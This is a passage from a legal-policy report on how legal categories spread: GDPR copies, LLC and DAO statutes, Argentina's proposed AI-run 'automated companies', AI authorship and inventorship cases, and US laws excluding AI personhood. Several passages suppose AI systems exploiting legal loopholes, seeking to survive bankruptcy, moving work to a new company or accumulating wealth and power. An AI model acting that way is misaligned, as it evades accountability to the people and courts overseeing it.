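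Boshe and Goberna Caride raise a cultural objection. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights contains no right to privacy and puts more emphasis on family and community than European law does. The African Union's own data protection treaty, adopted in 2014, asks states to recognise the rights of local communities, but the national laws passed so far don't. This supports Legrand's warning that a copied rule may mean something different in the country that adopts it. Almost all African constitutions protect privacy, however, so this evidence does not show that Africans value it less.

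### The United States keeps its own model

The United States has no general federal privacy law, although 24 states had passed comprehensive consumer privacy acts by July 2026, according to the commercial guide *Data Privacy Laws and Regulations You Need to Know*. Schwartz explains that American law treats privacy mainly as a consumer interest. People may trade their data, and the law intervenes against unfair or deceptive dealing. California's 2018 act, for example, generally allows a business to sell consumers' data until they tell it to stop. The GDPR instead requires an organisation to have a legal basis, such as consent, before it uses personal data.

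Other states' acts, including Virginia's and Colorado's, use the European terms "controller" and "processor", so a count of shared words would make these laws look more European than they are. In *The Limitations of European Data Protection As A Model*, Mercer (2020) questions whether the European approach is becoming the global standard, pointing to its differences from the American one.

### Europe reconsiders

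The EU is now considering loosening its own data protection rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws that it presented as a way to cut companies' costs. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which would have removed some information from the GDPR's scope.

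The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the existing definition but supported making it easier to use personal data to train AI. Rudl (2026) criticises the position in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* for often favouring the use of data over its protection. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the GDPR's final wording is uncertain.

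If the amendments pass, countries that copied the GDPR will keep the stricter text until their own legislatures change it, and could end up protecting personal data more strictly than the EU does. The adequacy test may also become easier to meet, because it compares foreign protection with the EU's own.

Hesse was first, but it could not have spread the category this way because it had no large market to close to foreign companies and no procedure for judging other countries' laws. The EU had both when it acted 25 years later, along with a ready-made text and experienced regulators. It also helped spread ideas from elsewhere, including the American duty to report data breaches. The jurisdiction that spreads a legal category need not be the one that invented it, so predicting where a category will first appear may not help much in predicting whose version others will copy.

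## What happens when places compete to offer a new kind of company?

The EU could spread its data protection rules because foreign companies wanted access to a large market. A small jurisdiction has no such market, but it can offer companies a legal form. A company can usually register in one place and do business in another. The place of registration collects the fees, and its lawyers and filing agents get work, while any harm the company does mostly happens elsewhere. A new company statute also costs little to write, so a small or remote place can gain a lot for its size. Delaware, with about a million residents, has more than two million registered companies, and taxes and fees on them have recently supplied over a quarter of the state's general revenue.

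Competing for company registrations is worthwhile only if other places respect them. American courts generally do under the internal affairs doctrine, which applies the law of the state of registration to relations among a company's owners and managers, wherever the company operates.

Rivals can copy a successful statute in a single legislative session, so being first may bring only a brief advantage. New Jersey attracted many of the largest American corporations in the 1890s by loosening its company law. Delaware copied much of that law in 1899, and when New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913, companies moved to Delaware. Delaware has kept its lead with a specialised business court and a century of decisions, which other states cannot copy by passing a law.

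### The limited liability company

In the 1970s, the owners of an American corporation had limited liability, meaning they could lose no more than they had invested. But the federal government taxed the corporation's profits twice, once when it earned them and again when shareholders received dividends. A partnership's profits were taxed only once, but at least one partner had to be personally liable for its debts. Some small corporations could avoid the double tax if they met strict limits on who could own their shares.

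The Hamilton Brothers Oil Company wanted both limited liability and partnership taxation. It had used a Panamanian form of company that offered something similar, and it asked Alaska to create an American version. When the Alaskan bill failed, the company took the idea to Wyoming, which enacted the first American limited liability company (LLC) statute in 1977. Germany had offered a comparable form of company since 1892, so Wyoming was first only within the United States.

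Wyoming could grant limited liability, but only the federal Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could decide how to tax the new companies. In 1980 the IRS agreed to tax Hamilton Brothers' LLC as a partnership, in a private ruling that no other business could rely on. At almost the same time, it proposed a regulation under which it would tax a business as a corporation if none of its members was personally liable. It later withdrew the proposal and spent several years studying the question. In the meantime, few businesses formed LLCs, and the only other state to pass an LLC statute was Florida, which did so in 1982 hoping to attract foreign investors.

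The IRS settled the matter in September 1988 with a public ruling on a Wyoming LLC. The IRS checked for four features of a corporation: limited liability, central management, continued existence after an owner leaves, and shares that owners can freely transfer. A business with at least three of them was a corporation for tax purposes. The Wyoming company had only the first two, so the IRS treated it as a partnership.

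| End of year | States with an LLC statute |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 1 |
| 1982 | 2 |
| 1988 | 2 |
| 1990 | 4 |
| 1991 | 8 |
| 1992 | 18 |
| 1993 | 36 |
| 1994 | 47 |
| 1996 | 50 |

Only one other state passed an LLC statute in the eleven years between the first statute and the ruling, but the remaining 48 did so within eight years after it. A 1986 tax reform also contributed, because it lowered the top personal tax rate below the top corporate rate, which made partnership taxation more attractive. But no state passed an LLC statute from 1986 through 1988, when businesses had that incentive but did not yet know how the IRS would treat LLCs, so the ruling better explains the timing.

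The IRS's test for whether a business counted as a corporation also influenced what the LLC statutes contained. Many legislatures copied the restrictions that had kept the Wyoming company from counting as one, such as dissolution when a member left, and some made them compulsory so that every LLC would pass the test. From 1997 the IRS let most unincorporated businesses choose how they would be taxed, so states could drop these restrictions.

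Competition explains part of this. Most small businesses register where they operate, so few states could expect to attract many from elsewhere. They had more reason to fear losing registrations to their neighbours, and local business lawyers wanted the form for their clients. Wyoming passed the first LLC statute, but Delaware, which passed its own fifteen years later, became the usual choice for large LLCs formed outside their home state.

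### Companies for decentralised organisations

Wyoming tried again in 2021 with a law for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO is a group whose members pool money and make decisions through programs on a blockchain, a transaction record shared among many computers. Members usually vote with digital tokens, and the programs carry out the result automatically.

A DAO that registers nowhere can expose its members to large debts. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* describes *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a case brought by people who lost money when a hacker stole funds from the bZx system. In 2023, a federal court in California found that a DAO could be a general partnership, in which each partner is personally liable for what the business owes.

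Wyoming lets a DAO register as a special kind of LLC. The DAO's founding document must identify the programs that run it, and either its members or those programs can manage it. It must keep an agent in Wyoming to receive legal papers, and it dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. Wyoming was the first state with a statute specifically for DAOs, although Vermont had created a "blockchain-based" LLC in 2018. Tennessee and the Marshall Islands followed Wyoming in 2022 and Utah in 2023. In 2024 Wyoming added a separate form for non-profit groups.

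This is a faster start than the LLC had, but the LLC spread much further after 1988. DAOs face a similar obstacle, since a state can limit members' liability but cannot decide how federal regulators will treat their tokens. Within months of American CryptoFed becoming the first DAO to register under the Wyoming law, the Securities and Exchange Commission moved to stop it from registering its tokens for sale. The LLC's history suggests that a federal decision in favour of DAOs could matter more than another state statute. But far fewer businesses need a DAO than need limited liability and a single layer of tax, so even a favourable decision might not lead every state to adopt the form.

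### Can software already run a company?

In most countries a company can let software make nearly all its decisions, as long as somebody holds the formal positions and accepts their duties. British law requires every company to have at least one human director, and Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human. LLC statutes are looser, because they leave most management questions to the operating agreement, a contract among the members.

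The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that this freedom already allows a company with no people in it. A person sets up an LLC as its only member and signs an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a particular program's output. The person then resigns. If the company survives the resignation, the program controls a legal person that can own property, make contracts and sue. The program still has no rights of its own, but its control of the company has much the same effect.

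Bayern's argument depends on what happens to an LLC without members. Under a model statute that many states have used, such a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override, because the statute does not list it among the rules that members cannot change. Where a state's law does not allow a company without members, he suggests setting up two LLCs that own each other.

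The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied in 2018 that courts would be unlikely to accept Bayern's reading. LLC statutes are written for companies with members, and the operating agreement is an agreement among those members. A judge could reasonably conclude that the legislature wanted an abandoned company to close, and that nobody can keep it open for ever by using a gap in a list of compulsory rules. Scherer's reading fits the purpose of the statutes better, although Bayern's follows their wording closely. No court has settled the question.

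The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could control companies. LoPucki thought such companies dangerous because criminals could use them and the usual punishments would not deter the companies themselves. LoPucki also doubted that governments could prevent them while jurisdictions compete for registrations, because a state that demanded to know who controls each company would lose business to one that did not. The disagreement with Scherer therefore matters less if even one jurisdiction expressly allows such companies.

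### Argentina's automated company

On 29 May 2026, Argentine President Javier Milei's administration sent Congress a bill to overhaul the country's 1972 companies law. According to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, the bill would let a company operate through algorithms or AI agents without any employees. Such a company would have to include the word "Automated" in its name. The bill would also create a separate type of company for DAOs.

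An automated company would be a legal person like any other, able to own assets, sign contracts and go to court. The AI running it would not become a legal person. The company would differ from existing ones in how few people it needs. El Cronista reports that current Argentine law does not provide for a company without people, whether as individuals or as representatives of other companies. In *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create ‘non-human companies’* (2026), a lawyer at the advisory firm BDO told the Buenos Aires Herald that the bill would be the first legislation of its kind in the world. That is plausible if it means the first statute to expressly allow such companies, but if Bayern is right, some American states have unintentionally allowed them for years.

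Accounts differ on how far the original bill removed people from companies. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that human shareholders would be optional. But Milei wrote that shareholders could choose which country's law governed the company's internal affairs, and that the company would have to disclose its ultimate owners. A company without shareholders would have nobody to make that choice and might have no owner to disclose.

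The rules for DAOs were stricter than the government's publicity suggested. The draft required human administrators, who would be liable if they acted dishonestly, abused their powers or broke the law. The person who set up the DAO would be liable for obligations incurred before it was registered. The DAO's own assets would cover its debts and any damage caused by its software. The DAO would also need a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules applied. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that, for automated companies, the bill let AI make administrative decisions without specifying that a human had to be responsible. According to legal commentary described by The Next Web, a director who configured or supervised the AI would still be responsible for what it did. This would be little help to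 an injured customer if the company had no such director.

Other parts of the bill would make automated companies easier to set up and harder to supervise. Any type of company could have a single member, which could itself be a single-member company. A company that stated no purpose could carry on any lawful business. Public registries could not impose conditions beyond those in the statute. Companies could also send internal disputes to arbitration and adopt foreign law in their bylaws. This might reassure investors who trust Delaware's law more than Argentina's, and Argentina could then offer some of the legal certainty that Delaware took a century to build.

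Argentina's government is openly competing for business. The Next Web describes three parts to its offer: no regulation of AI itself, the new kind of company, and low corporate tax. A separate bill, called Super RIGI, would give tax and customs incentives to investments of over US$1 billion. The lower house approved it by 130 votes to 106 in June, according to Convergencia Latina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026). Argentina is much larger than Delaware or Wyoming, but like them it lies outside the main centres of the industry it hopes to attract.

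### Milei and Harari

Milei presented the idea to foreign investors in the *Financial Times* in early June. According to RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026), he compared "non-human corporations" to the Dutch East India Company of 1602, which he credited with introducing limited liability. He wanted Buenos Aires to become for AI "what Amsterdam was for the age of sail". Limited liability let investors back risky voyages without staking everything they owned, and Milei expected it to encourage AI ventures in the same way.

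The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper on 8 June. He accepted that such companies could create enormous wealth but objected to the range of powers that come with legal personality. These include owning assets, trading internationally, taking people to court and donating to political campaigns, according to the Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026). Harari called legal personality a "master key" to financial, economic and political systems. He also warned of an "AI-state" whose inhabitants could be governed by non-human corporations, in a passage quoted by the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026).

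Harari's other main concern was punishment. According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, he argued that human executives may obey the law because they fear prison, but that prison cannot deter an AI, which might therefore take more risks or exploit more loopholes. He also used Milei's historical example against him. In 1619 the Dutch East India Company burned down the port of Jayakarta, and it later ruled the region from Batavia, the city it built there.

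Milei gave his full answer on 18 June in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026). He argues that legal personality gives an organisation its own assets, which injured people can claim. If AI-run firms are riskier than others, he reasons, the public has more need of identifiable assets. He would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection at all.

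Milei's argument compares the automated company with an AI that nobody can sue. But when people run a business through software without forming a company, those it injures can often sue them for everything they own, as the members of bZx discovered. Forming a company gives claimants a clear defendant but usually takes away their claim to the owners' personal assets. Claimants gain only if the people behind the software are impossible to find or have less money than the company. The argument applies equally well to a company with a human director, so it doesn't show why the law should stop requiring one.

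Milei pointed out a tension in Harari's position on punishment. Harari had written that an AI would do everything it could to avoid bankruptcy, which for it would be like death. Milei replied that an AI would then have more to lose than a human executive who risks prison, and would probably be more cautious. This is possible, but fear of bankruptcy can also encourage gambling. A company close to failure may take a large risk because it keeps the gains if it succeeds, while limited liability leaves its creditors with most of the loss if it fails. An AI system also may not care whether its company survives, and it would have little reason to if it could transfer its work to a new one.

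Milei had a stronger argument about the Dutch East India Company. It had an army and could make treaties because the Dutch state had granted it those powers, and no automated company would receive them. He added that AI makes it easier to start a business, so there might be many small firms instead of a few dominant ones. But Harari's worry about political donations does not depend on armies, and a country could address it by banning donations from automated companies while still letting them trade.

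### The bill changes in the Senate

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. He said he saw no reason to think that the new companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The objections concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The bill then stalled until the governing bloc revived the committee debate on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

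On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person after all, so that someone would answer for it if one of them caused a disaster. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) also reports that the government decided to change the provisions on automated companies after several weeks of objections.

The announcement left unclear whether the person in charge of the automated systems must be a human. Bullrich spoke of physical people being responsible, but also of a management body with at least one "legal person" competent to control automated systems. In law, a legal person can be another company. iProfesional likewise reports that either an individual or a legal entity could take on the role. If the final text allows a company to do so, claimants may have to trace responsibility through a second company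 to find a human, and that company may also have few assets.

A rival bill in the lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, avoids this problem. It would also give automated companies full legal personality and limited liability, but each would have to appoint a human living in Argentina to answer for the lawful operation of the system and for the company's obligations to tax authorities, workers and consumers. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, the managers and any members who had tolerated the vacancy would become personally liable for obligations that arose during it. Larger or riskier companies would need insurance against damage caused by their systems, and all would have to keep records that let investigators reconstruct important automated decisions.

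The rival bill shows that a country can create this category without removing human responsibility. The bill aims to attract foreign investment, so its drafters evidently did not think that requiring human responsibility would drive all investors away. It is unclear whether AI businesses would choose Argentina on those terms, since they could get much the same from an ordinary LLC with a human manager.

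At the time of Bullrich's announcement, the wording of the change was unsettled and the Senate was not expected to vote before the second week of September. The automated company remains a proposal, so Argentina is not yet a first mover.

### Must other countries recognise these companies?

A company registered in Buenos Aires would be of limited use if foreign courts and banks refused to deal with it. No worldwide treaty requires countries to recognise one another's companies. A convention drafted at The Hague in 1956 never came into force, so recognition depends on national law and on agreements between particular countries.

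Many countries, including the United States and Britain, normally recognise a company that was validly formed under the law of the place where it registered. Others have traditionally looked at where the company is really run, an approach called the real seat theory. Under it, a company that registers in one country but has its headquarters in another must meet the second country's requirements for forming a company. Argentina's existing law has a similar rule for foreign companies with their headquarters or main business there.

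Inside the EU, the Court of Justice has largely overridden the real seat theory. In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple had registered a company in Britain, where it did no business, to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. The court ruled that Denmark could not refuse to register the company's Danish branch. Later judgments required member states to recognise companies from elsewhere in the EU even after those companies moved their headquarters. If a member state created an automated company, the others would probably have to accept its existence, though they could still act against fraud. An Argentine company would have no such right to recognition. In 2021, after Britain had left the EU, a Munich court refused to treat a company registered in Britain but run from Germany as a British limited company.

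The real seat theory would be hard to apply to a company without human managers. A court might look for the servers, the people who maintain the software or the place where the company does most of its business, and these could be in three countries. If the court decided that the real seat was in its own country, it could treat the people behind the company as partners with unlimited liability.

A country that recognises a foreign company's legal existence can still require it to obtain a licence, pay tax and obey consumer law. Banks must identify the people who own or control their corporate customers, so an automated company with no such person might struggle to open an account. Like the first LLCs, it would depend on decisions by authorities that its home legislature does not control.

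## Which places have recognised or ruled out AI as an author, inventor or person?

Argentina's automated company would be a legal person run by an AI system, but the AI itself would have no legal status. Almost no jurisdictions have copied attempts to give AI a status of its own. Several countries copied a British copyright rule for works made by computers, but that rule treats a human as the author. No country has followed South Africa, which granted a patent listing an AI system as the inventor, or Saudi Arabia, which announced that a robot had become a citizen. Exclusion laws, which declare that AI systems cannot be legal persons, have spread further. Four American states have enacted them, and legislators in eight more have introduced similar bills.

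### Computer-generated works

The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 created the category of a computer-generated work, which is a work that a computer generates without a human author. Copyright normally belongs first to the author, so a work without one would have no owner. The Act therefore treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. Protection lasts 50 years from the year the work was made, instead of the author's lifetime plus 70 years, and nobody has the right to be named as the work's author.

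South Africa adopted the rule in 1992, New Zealand and India in 1994, Hong Kong in 1997 and Ireland in 2000. India's version names the person who causes the work to be created, while the other four use the British formula almost word for word. All five had inherited British copyright law, so their drafters could add the rule with little adaptation. The drafters can't have learned from its results, because the leading English case on it, *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, dates from 2006. The judge held that the designer of a video game, not the player, was the author of the images it displayed.

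In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US federal appeals court held that an AI system cannot be an "author" under the Copyright Act.

The UK has moved towards dropping the category. The government kept it after a consultation in 2022, saying that there was no evidence of harm and that AI was at an early stage. In December 2024 it opened another consultation, in which it favoured abolishing the protection unless respondents could show that it was beneficial. As with the GDPR, a repeal would not affect the copies in other countries' laws.

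### The DABUS patents

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist who also brought the copyright case, built an AI system called DABUS, which he said had devised a food container and a flashing emergency light without a human inventor. From 2018, he and a group of lawyers filed patent applications in many countries naming DABUS as the inventor. Patent law generally gives the right to a patent to the inventor, or to someone who obtained that right from the inventor, so Thaler had to explain how he could have obtained it from a machine that could not own or transfer property.

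South Africa granted the patent in July 2021. Its patent office checks whether an application is complete and in the proper form, but not whether the invention is new or the applicant is entitled to a patent. Nobody in authority had decided that an AI system could be an inventor, so the grant is weak evidence that South African law recognises AI inventors.

Two days later, Justice Jonathan Beach of Australia's Federal Court did decide the question, ruling in Thaler's favour. He reasoned that "inventor" describes whatever does the inventing, much as "dishwasher" can describe a person or a machine, and that Thaler could own the invention because he owned and controlled DABUS. In April 2022 five judges of the same court unanimously reversed the ruling, holding that the right to a patent has to start with a human inventor. Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal.

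The European Patent Office's appeal board rejected DABUS as an inventor in December 2021. A US federal appeals court did the same in 2022, followed by New Zealand's High Court and the UK Supreme Court in 2023 and Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2024. However, the German court let Thaler proceed with an application in which he named himself as the inventor and stated that he had prompted DABUS to produce the invention. This resembles the British approach to copyright, since both protect what a machine produced by crediting it to a human.

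These similar refusals are poor evidence that policy spread from one jurisdiction to another. Thaler put the same question to all these courts, and each applied a statute whose drafters had assumed that inventors were human.

### Electronic persons and Sophia

In February 2017 the European Parliament came closer than any other legislature to proposing legal personality for AI. By 396 votes to 123, it passed a resolution on robotics that asked the European Commission to consider several ways to compensate people harmed by robots. One long-term option was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they caused. The aim was to let victims claim compensation when they could not trace the harm to a particular human's fault.

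More than 150 experts in law, robotics and AI opposed legal personality for robots in an open letter in April 2018. They argued that the idea overestimated what robots could do and that no existing model of legal personality fitted. Robots with the status of humans would acquire human rights, they said, while robots with the status of companies would still need humans to represent and direct them. The signatories also feared that manufacturers would escape responsibility.

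The resolution was not binding, and the Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation of this kind, never proposed electronic persons. In 2019 the Commission's expert group on liability concluded that they were unnecessary because existing people or organisations could answer for the harm. The Parliament's resolution had also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, which could pay victims without creating a new kind of person. In 2020 the Parliament abandoned the idea too, in a resolution stating that AI systems have no legal personality. The Parliament's suggestion therefore never became EU law. Similarly, *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that several official bodies have considered and rejected company-style personality for AI.

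Saudi Arabia's announcement that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, received more attention but had less legal content. The government made it at a technology investment conference in Riyadh in October 2017. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, points out that the government has never released any document to substantiate the grant, and thinks it was probably a publicity stunt. Real citizenship would presumably have given Sophia legal personality, but there is no sign that the robot acquired any right or duty that a court could enforce. Critics objected that the country was honouring a machine while denying full citizenship rights to women and migrant workers.

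### The American exclusion laws

Idaho enacted the first exclusion law in 2022. The governor signed it on 31 March and it took effect on 1 July, according to the official record (Idaho Legislature, *House Bill 720*, 2022). Secondary sources give different enactment dates. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) gives late 2022, and *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) gives July.

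| State | In force | What it excludes | How it does so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 1 July 2022 | Environmental elements, AI, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects | Forbids granting them personhood |
| North Dakota | 12 April 2023 | Environmental elements, AI, animals and inanimate objects | Leaves them out of the definition of "person" in state statutes |
| Utah | 1 May 2024 | AI and ten other categories, including bodies of water, plants and weather | Forbids public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood |
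| Tennessee | April 2026 | AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines | Leaves them out of the definition of "person" in state statutes |

The two methods differ, although AI Frontiers describes all four laws as bans on AI personhood. A definition controls how courts read the word "person" in the state's statutes. It does not stop the legislature from creating a separate status for AI later, and it may not determine what judges can do where no statute applies. For this reason, Liebman does not count North Dakota's law as a true nonpersonhood statute.

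Utah's law is the most restrictive. It bars courts, local councils, agencies with power to make rules or decide cases, and the state legislature from recognising AI systems as legal persons. It also defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of artificial persons such as companies, so a court could not avoid the ban by treating an AI system as a corporation. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, challenged the law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). A trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 without ruling on whether the law was constitutional, because it did not consider the dispute suitable for a court to decide.

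### From rivers and animals to AI

AI was a minor concern in the early debates. Idaho's sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, told senators that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it worried that farm animals might gain legal rights. She conceded that nobody was seeking nonhuman personhood in Idaho and called the bill "proactive". Her main AI example was a planned brothel in Texas that would supposedly give its robots workers' rights. Liebman considers such stories apocryphal.

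Utah's debate was mostly about nature. Campaigners wanted legal personality for the shrinking Great Salt Lake, and a survey presented at a hearing found that 60% of Utahns supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting it. The sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, said environmentalists were using personhood "as a weapon". In 2020, Florida had already barred local governments from granting rights to nature, but that law did not mention AI.

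In North Dakota, the debate over AI inventors was part of the case for excluding AI from legal personhood. According to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023), the bill's sponsor, Representative Cole Christensen, had read about rivers becoming legal persons. He then found an article arguing that a legislature could make AI a legal person and an inventor. A supporter of the bill warned that an AI system granted personhood in South Dakota would have rights in North Dakota too. States had banned same-sex marriage partly because of a similar fear that they would have to recognise marriages from other states.

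Tennessee's law is the first of the four to deal only with machines. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the law's sponsors mentioned AI chief executives, attempts to run AI systems for public office, and people who had died by suicide after becoming attached to chatbots. The original bill also excluded AI from the terms "life" and "natural person", and defined a human being as existing from fertilisation. In April 2026 the state senate replaced all of this with a single clarification of "person", according to LegiList's *SB 837*. Some guides, including Orrick's *Tennessee*, still describe the broader version.

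Other recent bills address AI minds and relationships as well as legal status. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes under state law and prevent them from becoming spouses or domestic partners. A Wisconsin bill would also have barred AI from marrying. Some of these bills would stop AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office. Ohio's bill covers future systems as well as present ones because its definition of AI, quoted in *Ohio House Bill 469*, expressly includes artificial superintelligence.

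### What the states copied

The wording is good evidence that North Dakota's drafters used Idaho's law. Their first version listed the same four categories in the same order, then added corporations and government bodies. It also protected the existing status of any "legal person in or of any municipality, organization, corporation", an awkward phrase that appears in Idaho's statute. The state senate later cut most of this text and moved the four categories into a definition.

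North Dakota's law also contains a drafting error that Idaho had corrected. Nichols's first Idaho bill denied personhood to "animals", and she replaced it within days, apparently after realising that humans are animals. North Dakota's law excludes "an animal" without qualification. A court is unlikely to read this as excluding humans, because the same definition says that a person includes an individual.

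Utah's list became the more popular model. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri used Utah's eleven categories and definitions. The Washington bill came three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River, so AI was on its list mainly because Utah had included it.

The newer bills use different wording, and Ohio's bill and Missouri's non-sentience bill both deny that AI can have "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". The shared wording does not show which state copied the other, and both may have taken it from a campaign group. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary by researchers who investigated all the exclusion bills, reports near-verbatim text in many of them and ample evidence of coordination between states.

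Learning can't explain this spread, since no state had granted an AI system personhood, so there were no results to study. Emulation and organised campaigning are better explanations. Idaho's example clearly influenced North Dakota, but there is less reason to think it led to Tennessee's law, which has a different target and shares little wording with Idaho's.

Republicans controlled all four states when they enacted their laws, which fits the recent pattern of laws spreading among states controlled by the same party. But four adoptions are too few to test that explanation, and the issue does not divide legislators neatly by party. Tennessee's House passed its bill 93 to 2, so most of its Democrats voted for it. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2.

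### Would exclusion keep people accountable?

The practical case for ruling out AI personhood is that companies could use it to avoid paying for harm. Kalantry explains that someone injured by an AI person might be able to sue only the AI, which could have no money. Argentina's automated companies pose the same danger. The law could require an AI person to hold assets or insurance, but its developer might provide too little. Courts can sometimes make owners pay what their company owes, but they seldom do, and Kalantry expects that this remedy would not adequately protect victims of AI either.

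This is a good reason not to give AI the same protection as a company, but an exclusion law doesn't necessarily make anyone accountable. AI systems already have no legal personality, and victims still struggle to establish whether the developer, the user or someone else is liable. California has dealt with part of this problem by preventing defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A state could adopt that rule without an exclusion law.

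Some scholars think that legal personality could make advanced AI easier to control. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued for letting such systems own property and make contracts. According to AI Frontiers, an AI system with its own goals would need money or computing power to pursue them, and might obey the law if a court could take these away. The system would need to respond to incentives, but it would not need to be conscious. Its assets could also compensate victims, as Milei argued for automated companies.

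No one knows whether AI would respond in this way, as AI Frontiers acknowledges. Legislatures can compensate victims in other ways, such as strict liability, which makes a developer or user pay without proof of fault. Exclusion laws therefore rule out an untested tool that current AI systems do not seem to need. Losing it would matter more if autonomous agents began to cause harm that no human could reasonably be made to pay for.

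### Power and human dignity

Another argument for exclusion is that legal rights could help AI systems gain power. A system that could own property and control companies might become very wealthy. Developers can also copy AI systems cheaply, so if each copy had a vote, one company could create a huge bloc of voters. AI Frontiers takes these risks seriously but prefers narrower laws, such as a ban on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts. It adds that a sufficiently powerful system might accumulate wealth without any legal status.

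None of the four enacted exclusion laws addresses whether an AI system can run a company that is itself a legal person. If Bayern is right that existing American company law allows this, an AI could get around the ban even in Idaho or Utah. The bills that would bar AI from corporate office deal with this more directly, but a company might still comply by appointing a human officer who simply follows an AI's instructions.

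Many supporters care more about human dignity than about liability or power. Representative Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsors Ohio's bill, bases it on the Christian doctrine that only humans are made in God's image. Nichols told Kalantry that natural rights are rooted in "human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms". Witnesses in North Dakota argued that extending human rights to computers, animals and nature would degrade those rights.

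Opponents reply that companies are already legal persons without being human. Idaho senator Michelle Stennett raised this during the debate, and Nichols answered only that the bill would not affect companies. Kalantry finds the lawmakers' reasoning inconsistent because Idaho and Utah justify treating embryos as people by saying they are genetically human, yet make an exception for corporations. A defender of the laws could answer that companies act through humans and exist to serve human purposes, whereas an advanced AI might do neither. That distinction would be consistent, but it is a stronger argument for withholding human rights from AI than for denying it even a limited legal status.

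### Have the states acted too soon?

The main objection is that legislatures are settling an open scientific question. The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the laws or bills the Review examined contains an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. If AI systems did become conscious, a law written before then could discourage officials from protecting them.

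A later legislature can amend or repeal these exclusion laws, including Utah's ban on recognition by the legislature, because they are ordinary statutes. The Regulatory Review therefore overstates the point when it says that they close the question permanently. The more realistic risk is that officials and researchers will treat the question as closed. The Regulatory Review compares the laws to the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred a US health agency from using certain funds to promote gun control. The amendment did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%. The comparison is imperfect because the exclusion laws do not restrict research funding.

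Supporters can reply that a ban is meant to come early. It is easier to pass before companies and users depend on AI personhood, and it prevents a judge from creating the status without a vote. Judges seem unlikely to do that at present. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* cites a 2021 survey of American court decisions that found little support among judges for extending legal personality.

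Declarations that AI is not sentient are harder to defend than bans on personhood. A legislature can decide who may own property or marry, but it cannot make an AI system conscious or unconscious by passing a law. It also doesn't need to settle that question to keep companies liable, since it could provide that no claim about an AI's consciousness reduces its developer's responsibility. The declarations are also unlikely to protect children from unhealthy attachments to chatbots, as some sponsors hope they will, because a child's experience of a chatbot doesn't depend on its legal status.

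The Regulatory Review suggests adding a ten-year expiry date to laws that deny AI personhood, so that legislators would have to vote again, or requiring a review if a body such as the US National Academies found that the science had materially changed. Britain has a standing committee that advises on animal sentience as evidence develops. A state that adopted one of these arrangements could still deny personhood to every current AI system, and its companies would remain just as liable for the harm their products cause.

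## Has the EU's AI Act shaped AI law in other countries?

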